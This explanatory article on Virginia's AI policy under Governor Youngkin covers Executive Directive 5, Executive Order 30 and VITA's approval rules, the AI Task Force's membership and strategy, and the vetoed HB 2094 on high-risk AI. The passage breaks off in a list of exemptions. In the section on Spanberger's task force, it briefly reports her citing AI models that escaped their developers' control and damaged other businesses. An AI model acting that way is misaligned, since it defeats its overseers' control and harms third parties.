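# Glenn Youngkin's AI policy in Virginia: Executive Directive 5, Executive Order 30, the AI Task Force and the veto of HB 2094

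## Executive Directive 5 and Executive Order 30: rules for state agencies, schools and police

Glenn Youngkin, a Republican and former private-equity executive, was governor of Virginia from January 2022 to January 2026. In September 2023 he ordered a study of how the state government should use artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2024 he put standards for state agencies and guidelines for schools into effect, and called for standards for police. In March 2025 he vetoed HB 2094, a bill that would have placed duties on private companies whose AI systems help decide matters such as hiring and housing.

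Virginia does not let a governor serve two terms in a row, so Youngkin could not run again in 2025. Democrat Abigail Spanberger won that election by about fifteen points and took office in January 2026, according to WTOP's *What’s included in Virginia Gov. Abigail Spanberger’s first 10 executive orders* (2026).

A Virginia governor can instruct the executive branch without a vote of the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Youngkin did so through executive directives and executive orders, basing both on Article V of the state constitution, which makes the governor chief executive. Spanberger cited the same article, plus two sections of the state code, in the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (2026). These instructions last until a later one changes or withdraws them. They apply to state agencies and, through agency contracts, to the firms that sell to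 the state, but imposing a general duty on private companies requires a statute.

The General Assembly passes statutes and the governor can veto them. To override a veto, two-thirds of the members present in each chamber must vote for the bill again, including a majority of all members elected to that chamber. In 2025, Democrats held 51 of 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of 40 in the Senate. With everyone present, an override would have needed votes from 16 Republican delegates and six Republican senators.

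Two offices handled most of the state's AI work. Youngkin created the Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) in 2022 to review and cut state regulation, with a target of streamlining 25% of regulatory requirements. It had a staff of four, according to its *End of Administration Report* (2026). The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), led by a chief information officer (CIO), is the state's central technology agency. It supplies computers, networks and security to 65 executive branch agencies and oversees their technology purchases, according to *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025), a briefing by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). JLARC is the General Assembly's audit body, and its briefing is the main outside assessment of how the AI rules have worked.

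### Executive Directive 5

Youngkin signed Executive Directive 5 (ED 5) on 20 September 2023 and gave ORM 86 days, until 15 December, to finish the study. He explained the urgency in the directive's text, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Recognizing the Risks and Seizing the Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), writing that federal and state policymakers were trying to understand AI and set guardrails, but "the pace is too slow".

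The assignment was large for such a small office, even with help from the CIO and cabinet secretaries. For law and regulation, ORM had to review existing privacy and intellectual property law with the attorney general's office and recommend uniform standards for state agencies. The education and workforce section called for guidelines against cheating, a review of AI tutoring, and a plan to bring AI into school and college courses. For the modernisation of government, ORM had to find useful applications of AI, draft ethical guidelines for state decisions, and assess how AI would affect state employees' jobs. The economic development section covered start-ups, the industries likely to gain, the jobs likely to disappear, and the electricity AI would require, a matter of current debate in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

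The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Directive on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the same directive more narrowly, listing its four areas as legal protections, policy standards, IT safeguards and education. This list matches the 2024 order more closely, since that order did not set separate standards for jobs or electricity.

The technical work began before ED 5. The revision history of VITA's *Enterprise Solutions Architecture [ESA] Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the first version to 4 August 2023, more than six weeks earlier. VITA revised it in August after comments from the consultancy Gartner, and again in November after public comment.

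### What Executive Order 30 required, and of whom

Executive Order 30 (EO 30) followed on 18 January 2024. Its first two parts, the policy standards and the IT standards, are the binding ones. According to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *EO 30*, the policy standards contain ethical principles, a test of whether there is a business case for AI, a mandatory approval process, disclaimers for whatever AI produces, checks on outside vendors and protections for citizens' data. The IT standards set technical requirements for new and existing tools, AI inside larger systems, and software that agencies write themselves or buy. Youngkin ordered VITA to publish both sets of standards and every executive branch agency to follow them.

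VITA staff told agencies in May 2024 that the term "executive branch agency" includes boards, commissions and public colleges (Heslinga, Smith and Cherkis (2024), in *Executive Order 30 and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Research and teaching are exempt. According to VITA's *AI frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, a professor can use AI in a course without registering it, but an admissions office that ranks applicants with AI needs approval. The rules apply to private firms only as suppliers to the state.

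Youngkin gave schools advice through a set of education guidelines. He directed the Department of Education and the State Council of Higher Education for Virginia (SCHEV), in consultation with the community colleges, to supply tools, teaching resources and support under them. The Commonwealth of Virginia's guidelines open with AI's promise for "more efficient, universal, and deeper learning" and then turn to the need to manage its risks. The Virginia Community College System's *Virginia's AI Guidelines for Educators* summarises the main principles: AI should never fully replace teachers, who develop students' critical thinking and character, and any use of it should "do no harm", which includes following the state's AI standards and protecting privacy. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, noted that the guidelines call for school leaders to give teams of teachers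 chances to explore AI tools directly, and encourage training and the sharing of what teachers learn.

Colleges received a more detailed guide in September 2025, twenty months after the order. Two George Mason University professors wrote it, drawing on discussions at a summit held there (Shehu and Seshaiyer (2025), in *Reference Guide for AI Integration in Education in the Commonwealth of Virginia*). SCHEV welcomed the guide as support for EO 30 but said it did not represent the council's own positions, so it has even less force than the guidelines.

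George Mason University (2026) examined 50 of Virginia's roughly 130 school divisions and found that 27 had published AI guidelines and 20 had not. The other three had guidelines that were partial, restricted or unfinished. Formal policies, which are binding, were concentrated in Northern Virginia and Hampton Roads, and the researchers found few or none in Southwest Virginia, Southside and the Shenandoah Valley. Local boards were free to ignore the state's guidelines, and two and a half years after their release, many had not written their own.

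Youngkin asked the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security and the attorney general's office to write standards for state law enforcement. They had nine months, the Center for Data Innovation reported, and local forces could get guidance on request. Woods Rogers' *Overview of Virginia’s AI Executive Order*, a law firm's client alert, lists law enforcement among the groups the order would affect. The standards were still to come when the AI Task Force, the order's advisory group, began work in October 2024. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force* listed "Law Enforcement Standards" for both local and state police as forthcoming.

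The published document is a set of "model guidelines", although the order had called for standards. Virginia Office of Regulatory Management staff attributed the later date to further consultation but did not explain the change of name, and the file on the office's website is still called "Standards". The most likely explanation is that city police and county sheriffs do not answer to the governor, so a single text for every force in the state could only be a model for most of them. As a result, state forces also got guidelines instead of standards. However, the State Police are an executive branch agency, and VITA's general rules on approval and data still cover them.

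According to JLARC, EO 30 also included an examination of safeguards to protect children from online predators, which Youngkin assigned to the secretaries for public safety and for health.

### A permit-checking tool, from proposal to use

A state agency might, for example, seek approval for software that reads permit applications and flags missing documents. The Department of Environmental Quality and the Department of Education both launched pilots of this kind.

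The agency first has to decide whether the software counts as AI. The definition that Heslinga and colleagues presented covers systems that learn from large volumes of data and make predictions or recommendations. It excludes ordinary software automation and workflows. The rules therefore apply to a model that reads an attached site plan and flags it as incomplete, but not to a form that can't be submitted while a box is empty.

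The agency then needs a business case. Under VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), the current version of the policy standards, shorter waits for a government service are an acceptable purpose, but AI must also be the best solution. The agency must therefore compare alternatives, such as a simpler form, and analyse costs and benefits. It must also state whether the tool will recommend something to a person or decide by itself.

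In the 2024 procedure the application then moved as follows:

1. The agency's information security officer entered the tool in the AI registry, with its purpose, the sensitivity of its data, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and its data sets.
2. The agency's IT representative opened a request in a second computer system, where the representative and the agency head approved it.
3. VITA carried out a governance review, and the state CIO made a recommendation.
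4. VITA emailed the request to the cabinet secretary responsible for the agency, who gave or withheld final approval.

In January 2026, ORM described these three approvals, by agency head, state CIO and secretariat, as a process "designed to move quickly". VITA advises agencies to get the AI use approved before VITA's security vetting of the vendor, so that they do not pay to vet a product they cannot deploy.

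VITA revised the review chain in June 2026. The agency's IT representative and security officer now review first, followed by VITA and the CIO, and then the Secretary of Administration. The revision removed the agency head from the chain and gave the Secretary of Administration the reviews that had been divided among the cabinet secretaries.

After approval, the agency has continuing duties under the same VITA policy. The tool counts as an "external" system because it analyses information about individual applicants, even if only employees see its output. If it lists the gaps and an employee decides whether to send the application back, the applicant should see a notice that the decision "was created with assistance from artificial intelligence". If the software rejects applications itself, the notice must attribute the decision to AI, and the agency must notify applicants beforehand. In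 either case, the agency must disclose how it uses AI to reach the decision, how far people check the result, and any way to appeal.

The data rules are strict for an administration that disliked regulation, though the current text includes revisions made under Spanberger. The tool may use only the data it needs. The vendor may not train its commercial products on applicants' personal information, and must delete what it holds within 90 days of the contract's end unless the law requires otherwise. Confidential data may go only into private systems closed to outside users.

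People must also check the tool's results for bias and unintended consequences. The policy bans "black box" AI, meaning systems whose decision logic nobody can explain, from "any decision-making or approval process." This rule may be stricter than intended. Read literally, it would keep large language models out of permit work, since even their developers cannot fully explain a given output. An agency could argue that an employee makes the decision and the model only prepares the file, but the wording does not obviously allow for that.

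### Money, uses and the regulatory pilot

The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced $600,000 for pilots to test EO 30's new standards. It described the money as "proposed" in the governor's budget, which makes it a request to the General Assembly. The AI chapter of ORM's closing report describes the pilots but doesn't give their cost or the source of the funds, so neither document shows that the $600,000 was appropriated or spent.

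The administration's main figure for results is a count of more than 120 uses of AI being "studied or applied" across the state government. It comes from the AI Task Force's statement, which ORM appended to its January 2026 report. The examples include website translation, cybersecurity and faster handling of permits and claims. The count can include uses that were only being studied, and it does not show how many tools were in daily use or whether they worked.

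According to JLARC, the registry held over 180 proposed or existing uses on 31 October 2025, of which VITA had approved over 90. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reports that VITA put the approvals at 112 by 10 November, the day of JLARC's briefing. Most of the examples are modest. The Virginia Racing Commission uses AI to transcribe its hearings, the Department of Corrections to monitor its facilities, and the Department of Transportation to judge when roads need paving. VITA had also made a translation tool and Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to every executive branch agency, and almost all of them used both.

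JLARC also called the registry "out of date and incomplete". Agencies did not regularly update the status of their entries, and some were unsure what to register. Others had not reported their uses and so had skipped the approval process, and JLARC could not tell whether those tools met the standards. This is serious because the state relies on the registry to know how its agencies use AI. However, JLARC had interviewed only a small number of agencies and did not know how common the non-reporting was.

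Agencies also complained about VITA's guidance. Kimberly Sarte of JLARC told legislators that "VITA does not have one singular voice around AI for agencies" and that different teams gave different answers to the same question, Virginia Mercury reported. Bob Osman, the state CIO, did not respond to the complaints directly but pointed to the growing number of approved uses. VITA was already planning a resource team and a simpler registry.

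ORM's claim that Virginia was ahead of "essentially every other state" is also somewhat overstated. In a 2024 survey of state CIOs that JLARC cited, 61% of states had a registry of AI uses and 67% had policies on responsible use and security. These central parts of Virginia's approach were therefore common, though its combination of agency, school and police documents may still have been unusual.

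In the most ambitious pilot, an AI tool would scan all of Virginia's regulations and guidance documents for redundancies, needless wording and conflicts with statute. Youngkin ordered the scan on 11 July 2025 in Executive Order 51 (the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025)). The order also made AI part of each regulation's four-yearly review, starting with reviews after 31 December 2025. Both people and AI tools were to have a role, according to Government Technology.

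The contractor was Vulcan Technologies, a start-up that incorporated in April 2025 and won the work in May. One of its founders explained the method in Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations*. The company first put statutes, regulations and case law into one database. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, then traced each regulatory provision to the law behind it and separated provisions that a statute spells out from those an agency devised under delegated power. In a mismatch, for example, a regulation might set a $300 fine where the statute sets $200.

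ORM later wrote that this pilot began under EO 30 and that Youngkin issued Executive Order 51 after it "proved highly successful". Elsewhere in the same report, ORM wrote that Executive Order 51 launched the pilot, and the July press release says the same. Even if the pilot began first, the claim of success was based on about two months of work by a new company.

Agencies had streamlined 26.8% of regulatory requirements before the order and 35.7% by January 2026, but ORM did not separate the AI tool's contribution from that of the agencies' other work. The tool's effect is clearer for guidance documents, where the cut in total length rose from 47.9% to 49.7% over the same six months. ORM attributed almost all of that reduction to deleting whole documents. The tool had suggested shortening most of the remaining documents by between 10% and 50%, but many agencies said they had run out of time.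 ORM also acknowledged that Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the laws that authorise them, which makes an AI search for conflicts slow and prone to false alarms.

Inside Climate News' *Virginia Governor Boosts Artificial Intelligence to Fill Jobs, Cut Regulations* raised a different objection, that the state was adding to the demand for energy-intensive data centres. Youngkin had asked for a study of that problem in ED 5.

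### The rules in late 2026

EO 30 is no longer in force. VITA's web page for the *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)*, which lists material from as recently as October 2026, marks the order "RESCINDED" but doesn't give a date or name the order that rescinded it. The page also lists Youngkin's order banning the Chinese AI model DeepSeek from state technology, but doesn't mark it as rescinded.

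The standards for agencies have outlasted the order. VITA still publishes the IT standard, and it reissued the policy in June 2026 with fuller instructions on disclaimers and a new section on agencies' own oversight. The policy cites sections of the state code on the powers of the CIO and the duties of agency heads as its authority, so it does not depend on EO 30, although VITA's answers to agencies still describe certain systems as covered by the order. The school and police guidelines lack that statutory support, and their official standing is now doubtful, although school boards and local police were free to disregard them from the start.

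## The AI Task Force: members, meetings and recommendations

Youngkin named the AI Task Force on 16 October 2024, nine months after he called for it in EO 30. Its members were volunteers who could only advise. State officials still approved each AI tool, and only the General Assembly could pass a law.

The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) ran the task force. According to ORM's *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, members would advise both the executive and the legislature on the standards and guidelines under EO 30, agencies' compliance with them, pilot programmes, possible AI legislation, and AI policy elsewhere. They would meet twice a year, online or in person, and the meetings would be open to the public. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024) added that the group would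 help agencies choose cost-effective tools and get the most from their spending.

Two meetings a year left little time to examine individual tools, so the group could realistically give only general advice.

### Members

| Background | Member | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-policy institutes | Tim Hwang | Senior technology fellow, Institute for Progress |
| | Sam Hammond | Senior economist, Foundation for American Innovation |
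| | Zach Graves | Executive director, Foundation for American Innovation |
| Universities | Isi Ero-Johnson | Dean of the School of Science, Hampton University |
| | Jamil Jaffer | Professor, Antonin Scalia Law School, George Mason University |
| | Naren Ramakrishnan | Professor of engineering, Virginia Tech |
| | Zack Kass (on the 2026 roster only) | Executive adviser, McIntire School of Commerce, University of Virginia |
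| Education bodies | Richard Culatta | Chief executive, International Society for Technology in Education |
| | Paige Kowalski | Executive vice president, Data Quality Campaign |
| Business | John Bailey | Founder, Vestigo Partners |
| | Lori Jennings | Founder, Jennings ProSearch |
| Former officials | Bill Cleveland | Former vice mayor of Alexandria |

Official counts of the members differ. The governor's office announced ten experts in October 2024 without naming them, while ORM's overview lists eleven people. ORM may have added someone after the announcement, or the governor's office may have miscounted. The January 2026 roster lists twelve people: the same eleven plus Kass. ORM had reserved the right to add members for "additional perspectives", and it probably added Kass on that basis.

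The later roster also lists Bailey as a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so a third of the members had posts at policy institutes. Cleveland, a former Capitol Police officer, was the only member listed with a police background, although the group was supposed to advise on police standards. No member's listed post was with a civil-rights group, a consumer group or a trade union, the organisations most likely to speak for people rejected by an AI system for a job or a flat. In their final report, the members called their range of perspectives "wide and bipartisan", but also wrote that they all shared Youngkin's vision for AI in Virginia.

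### Three meetings, one of them before the veto

The task force held three public meetings, according to the closing report of the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management. The first was on 9 December 2024. The longest item on the office's agenda was a discussion of "How Virginia Can Win in the AI Space". Its six topics included a favourable regulatory climate, infrastructure, workforce training and the promotion of the AI industry. A second discussion, on guardrails, covered classifying AI risks and assessing existing safeguards and laws. A third covered fairness and integrity in schools' use of AI.

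The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Agenda for AI Task Force* (2025) had no separate item on guardrails for the 3 June 2025 meeting. It scheduled a general discussion of where Virginia had to compete "to win the race to be the top state for AI", with regulation as one of four examples. State officials were then to give short presentations on education, workforce training, cybersecurity and the pilot in which AI scanned Virginia's regulations. The pilot's inclusion on the agenda, more than five weeks before Youngkin signed Executive Order 51, supports the office's claim that the pilot began before that order.

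ORM's closing report does not date the third meeting. ORM director Reeve Bull wrote only that the group met during 2024 and 2025. If it met twice a year, the third meeting would have been in late 2025, and only one meeting would have taken place before Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025.

That one meeting came about two months before the General Assembly passed the bill. Neither agenda mentions HB 2094, and the closest item is the December discussion of existing laws. The group's final report and ORM's closing report do not mention the bill either. These documents do not show whether Youngkin's staff or legislators asked individual members about it. Such a request would have fit the group's mandate, which included possible legislation, and Youngkin mentioned the task force in his veto message.

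### The final report

EO 30 called for recommendations twice a year, but in its closing report ORM cited only one set, the Virginia AI Task Force's *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026). The task force published it on 14 January 2026, days before Youngkin left office. Much of the strategy lists the administration's achievements, and many of its recommendations are to continue existing work.

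Education gets the most space. Seventy-five school systems had received support from a generative AI training programme, and colleges were partners in 15 experimental "lab schools". The members wanted high academic standards so students would learn to reason for themselves rather than depend on AI. They recommended short courses for teachers and students, including practice recognising false information from AI, and encouraged school divisions to write their own policies. They also wrote that every example of AI improving learning followed the state's guidelines. They cited no survey for this, and it is hard to see how they could have known, since school boards were free to ignore the guidelines.

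The members adopted the goal of Virginia Works, the state's workforce agency, that every working-age Virginian should have at least basic training in AI and digital skills by 2030. A state website already offered free Google courses. The proposed measures of success count training programmes, participants, employers and schools, but would not show whether the training helped anyone find or keep a job. The members also listed screening "large applicant pools" among AI's opportunities, but in that chapter they did not discuss the risk of discrimination. Hiring was one of the uses of AI that HB 2094 covered.

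The energy chapter starts from the uncertainty over how much electricity AI will need and gives no forecast. The members recommended that Virginia:

- work more closely with power companies on new generation and on connecting large users;
- steer data centres towards sites near power sources, including sites in South and Southwest Virginia, and let some draw power directly from a generator instead of through the public grid;
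- use AI to run the grid more efficiently;
- speed up approval of power plants and transmission lines, and upgrade existing lines with cables that carry more current.

They also wanted the state to prioritize new power generation so that residents would not face higher electricity bills. In 2023, Youngkin had asked about AI's electricity demand in ED 5, and two years later the answer was still general.

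The members endorsed VITA's central registry and approval process for state agencies and wanted agencies to use AI more, especially for routine work such as permits. They wrote that EO 30 ensures that a person reviews any AI output and makes the final decision. That may no longer be accurate, because VITA's June 2026 policy includes a notice for decisions that AI makes by itself.

Their praise for VITA also left out JLARC's finding, two months earlier, that the registry was outdated and incomplete. In October 2026 a state watchdog found that Virginia also had unclear AI rules and no guidance on risk assessment, according to *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026).

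### Six principles on regulation

The chapter on law begins with a warning that overregulation could kill a young industry. The members pointed to Europe as proof but gave no figures on investment or innovation there. Their argument about small firms is more specific: a rule that is a nuisance to a large company can keep a start-up out of the market altogether. They then offered six principles for Virginia's lawmakers and regulators:

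1. The main aim should be to expand and speed up innovation in Virginia, not to constrain it with new rules.
2. Companies and investors already have commercial reasons to make AI trustworthy, safe and secure. The state may need to add incentives.
3. Existing laws, including those on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection, intellectual property and defamation, already provide remedies for most misuses of AI. Before passing a law or creating a regulation, lawmakers and agencies should first establish "what gap, if any, exists in the current legal framework". New rules should be narrow, fill that gap and avoid harm to innovation and economic growth. Regulators should also bear in mind that "children may be at particular risk from misuse of AI" and ensure that proper protections exist.
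4. Private standards, professional credentials and university research can address most risks. The state can adopt such standards for its own contractors. It should consider regulation only when other approaches are "demonstrably insufficient".
5. Regulation should help people and businesses make good decisions, not limit their options. Disclosure is one of the most effective methods. Citizens should know "whether and how AI was used in reaching a decision that affects them". They and businesses can then allow for AI's limitations when they use its results, and judge which tasks to give it.
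6. AI can improve regulation itself, by making dense rules easier to understand and by helping agencies to review, compare and draft them. Agencies should continue the reviews under Executive Order 51.

Checking existing law for gaps first is a sensible way to avoid duplicate laws, but the members did not do this themselves. They named whole fields of law without testing any of them on a case, such as an applicant rejected by an employer's software. If the software discriminated, civil-rights law may offer a remedy, but the applicant can hardly use it without knowing that software was involved. The members' own advice on disclosure therefore points to a gap in the protection they described as mostly adequate. They did not say whether the law should require private employers, landlords or lenders to disclose their use of such software.

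The fourth principle is also harder to satisfy than the third. A legislator who finds a gap must still show that voluntary measures cannot fill it, which could mean waiting until those measures have failed.

The members were most willing to accept new rules for protecting children. They warned that AI can expose students to harmful material and online predators, and wrote that efficiency gains must not compromise student privacy or child safety. They allowed for "targeted regulatory changes" where existing protections fall short, but did not propose a particular law. Government Technology's *With Plans for All Sectors, Virginia Aims to Get Ahead of AI* describes the strategy as recommending targeted protections for privacy, civil rights and child safety. This somewhat overstates the recommendations, since the members cited privacy and civil-rights laws mainly as reasons new rules might be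 unnecessary.

### Spanberger's task force

In its closing report, ORM urged the next administration to keep the AI Task Force, appoint new members when appropriate and convene it at least twice a year. Spanberger instead created a new body on 18 September 2026 through *Executive Order 22* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026).

Spanberger's order covers both data centres and AI. For data centres, it sets out a framework on community engagement, the environment, energy costs, clean power and jobs. Developers must pay their fair share of the generation and grid investment they require, and the state's chief energy officer has 120 days to publish a planning toolkit for local governments. Beyer (2026) reports in *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers ‘accountable’* that the order followed a months-long budget fight over tax exemptions and did not impose a moratorium on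 development. Youngkin's advisers had also wanted to protect residents from higher bills, but their main remedy was to build power plants and lines faster.

Spanberger created a "rapid-response" AI task force to deal with the risks that technology companies impose on Virginians. She objected that companies build AI that users cannot control or avoid into their products, and use personal data, including children's, without permission. She also cited job losses, foreign actors seeking to build biological weapons, and AI models that had escaped their developers' control and damaged other businesses. She wrote that the federal government "has not met the moment", so states had to do more.

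The Chief Transformation Officer, the governor's counsel and the Secretary of Administration lead Spanberger's task force. A new AI Policy Planning Unit supports them, according to the order as quoted by lowkell (2026) in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*. Her task force is part of the administration and starts from harm by private companies, whereas Youngkin's consisted of outside volunteers, relied on ORM's small staff, and gave much of its attention to winning business for Virginia.

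The new task force's topics include worker displacement. Tsipursky (2026) argued in *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority Autonomous AI* that it should also consider how much AI agents may do before a person must approve their actions.

Like Youngkin, Spanberger would need a statute to regulate private companies in general. Within days of creating the task force, she called on Congress to set national rules for AI, Newsroom America reported. On 23 October she issued Executive Directive 6, which orders a statewide plan to prevent and respond to AI-related cyberattacks, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026).

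It is unclear whether Spanberger formally dissolved the AI Task Force, but it has very probably lapsed. The group existed under EO 30, which VITA now marks as rescinded, and Bull had already described the January 2026 strategy as coming at "the conclusion of its work". Spanberger's task force succeeds it on AI policy in general but has a different purpose.

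## HB 2094: what the bill would have required of companies

HB 2094, which Youngkin vetoed, would have made Virginia the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive law on discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025).

### From HB 747 to passage

Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced an earlier version of the bill, HB 747, in January 2024. Plural Policy's *HB 747* (2024) shows that it already required disclosures and impact assessments, with enforcement by the attorney general. A House committee postponed it to the 2025 session by voice vote on 5 February, according to LegiPlex's *Virginia House Bill HB747* (2024). The Joint Commission on Technology and Science, made up of seven delegates and five senators, then studied it. Maldonado sat on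 the commission's four-member AI subcommittee.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Palissery, 2024), the commission's study, suggested a risk-based approach. The state would leave spell-checkers and spam filters alone but require human oversight where an algorithm helps decide, for example, who receives public benefits. The study also identified a voluntary federal guide, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a possible basis for companies' duties. Enforcing HB 747 would have taken two lawyers, an investigator and a paralegal, at an estimated $559,708 a year.

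Colorado's AI Act, then a few months old, was one of the subcommittee's main points of comparison. At its September meetings, businesses and other interested parties objected that they could not always tell whether a software package contained AI. In October Maldonado said she planned to clarify the duty of care, give companies a chance to correct violations, add external audits, and avoid overburdening small businesses, according to the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024). The final bill included the duty of care and the chance to correct violations, but not the audits or an exemption for small firms. It only required the attorney general to consider a company's size when deciding whether to give it time to fix a violation.

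The commission endorsed HB 747 on 3 December 2024, but only "in concept", because Maldonado was still revising the draft. She filed the new version as HB 2094 on 7 January 2025.

The House passed the bill by 51 votes to 47 on 4 February. The Senate passed an amended version by 21 to 19 on 19 February, and the House accepted the amendments by 52 to 46 the next day, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025). FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) shows that every Democrat in both chambers voted for the bill each time. The only Republican to support it on the floor was Delegate Baxter Ennis, who voted no on 4 February and yes on 20 February. It is unclear why he changed his vote.

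Two Republicans, one of them Bryce Reeves, voted for the bill in the Senate's General Laws and Technology Committee on 12 February, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on HB 2094* (2025). Reeves voted against it in the finance committee two days later, and both senators voted against it on the floor.

### Which systems and decisions the bill covered

The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), covers a wide range of decisions but a narrower set of systems. A consequential decision is one with a major effect on whether someone is released from prison or court supervision, or gets education, access to employment, a financial service, health care, housing, insurance, a marital status or a legal service. Including release decisions would have had little practical effect, because the bill placed its duties on "persons" and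 excluded governments from that term. A parole board using a risk score would therefore not have been a deployer.

The bill defined a high-risk AI system as one meant specifically to make a consequential decision by itself, or to be a "substantial factor" in one. It defined "substantial factor" much more narrowly than ordinary English does. The AI output had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that the company used it without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". A credit score that a bank employee weighs against other evidence could be a substantial factor in the ordinary sense, but the bank would have had no duties under the bill for that system if its staff properly considered each score.

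The definition is less clear about rubber-stamping, where an employee clicks "approve" on every recommendation without real thought. The bill would have covered such a system if a lack of meaningful consideration was enough by itself, but not if human involvement also had to be missing. The drafters told courts to read consumer protections broadly, which favours covering it, but a company could still have argued the opposite from the wording.

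The bill also excluded AI meant for a narrow procedural task, for improving work a person has already finished, for detecting patterns in past decisions, or for preparatory work before an assessment. It listed 19 excluded technologies as well. Many, such as calculators and spreadsheets, were unlikely to be regulated anyway. More important exclusions covered anti-fraud tools without facial recognition, and chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations under a policy against discriminatory or unlawful content. An employer who asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applications might have avoided the bill's requirements, while one who used a specialised hiring tool for the same work would not.

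The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of a protected trait, such as age, race, sex, disability, religion, veteran status, reproductive health or limited English proficiency. Because the definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, the bill probably banned no new kind of discrimination. It relied on existing law to determine what was unlawful, and required companies to check for discrimination in advance and to tell people about the AI.

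### Whether workers counted as consumers

The bill would have protected "consumers", defined as Virginia residents acting in an individual or household context. It excluded anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context", but listed access to employment among the consequential decisions. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, noticed the conflict and described hiring as only "potentially" within the bill.

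The bill probably covered job applicants. Otherwise, its reference to access to employment would have had almost no purpose, and courts usually avoid reading a law that way. Another clause excluded AI acquired for the federal government but made an exception for decisions about employment and housing, which suggests the drafters thought the bill covered both.

Existing employees have a much weaker case for coverage, because someone up for promotion or dismissal is acting in an employment context and already has access to employment. The bill therefore probably would not have covered an AI system that chose whom to lay off.

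### A tenant-screening system, from sale to rejection

A company might build and sell software that scores a Virginia landlord's applicants using their rental applications, credit reports and eviction records, and the landlord might let it reject everyone below a certain score. Under HB 2094, the software would have been a high-risk AI system, the company its developer and the landlord its deployer. If the software only collected the records for a leasing agent who judged each application, it would probably have counted as preparatory, and the bill would not have applied.

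The developer must use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination in the uses it intended and agreed by contract. Before supplying the software, it must give the landlord:

- a statement of the intended uses and benefits;
- the system's known limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination;
- an account of how it tested the system and what it did to reduce those risks;
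- a description of the outputs, with instructions on how to use and monitor the system and how not to use it;
- enough information for the landlord to complete an impact assessment.

The developer might, for example, have had to warn that the system gives low scores to people with short credit histories, which could disfavour younger applicants. It would have had to update the documents within 90 days of a substantial modification. It could have withheld trade secrets, but would have had to tell the landlord it was doing so and on what basis. Developers of high-risk generative AI would also have had to make synthetic content, such as images and audio, detectable as AI output, with exceptions for most text.

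The landlord has a similar duty of care. Before using the software, it needs a risk-management programme, which means a written policy on who will look for discrimination and how they will find, record and reduce it. The landlord must also complete an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, outputs, accuracy, foreseeable discrimination and monitoring, and a new one for each significant update. It must keep the records, including the raw data used for evaluation, for at least three years after it last uses the software, and make available a summary of how it manages the risk of discrimination.

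The landlord would have had to give applicants a notice no later than when the system interacted with them. The notice would have had to explain the system's purpose, the decision at stake, which personal characteristics the system assessed and how, why they were relevant, and what part people played in the process, and to include the landlord's contact details. HB 2094 would have legally required many private companies to make the kind of disclosure that the AI Task Force later recommended.

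The landlord would have had to tell a rejected applicant the result without undue delay. If the AI system used personal data that the applicant had not supplied directly, such as the credit report, the landlord would also have had to state the main reasons for the rejection, how far the AI contributed, what type of data it processed and where that data came from. The applicant could have corrected errors in the data and appealed. A person would have had to review the appeal if that was "technically reasonable and practicable".

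These rights would have depended heavily on the source of the data. If the software had rejected the same person using only the income and employment details on the application form, the landlord would not have owed an explanation or appeal. Tenant screening usually draws on outside records, so most rejected renters would have qualified, but a job applicant whom software rejected based only on a CV would not have.

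### Presumptions and exemptions

A judge would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out the bill's specific duties. The attorney general would have had to produce evidence to the contrary.

Companies could also have met many of the specific duties by following a recognised framework. The bill named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and accepted other nationally or internationally recognised ones. A system that conformed to one of these, "or parts thereof", would have been presumed to meet the bill's "related requirements". This was generous to companies and could have been difficult to apply. NIST's framework is guidance without a pass mark, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI more than any single product. The bill also did not list the related requirements. They would surely have included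 risk management, but following a framework probably could not have replaced the notice and explanation owed to a rejected tenant.

Several industries had their own exemptions:

- Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders counted as compliant if they answered to a regulator whose published guidance or rules covered high-risk AI.
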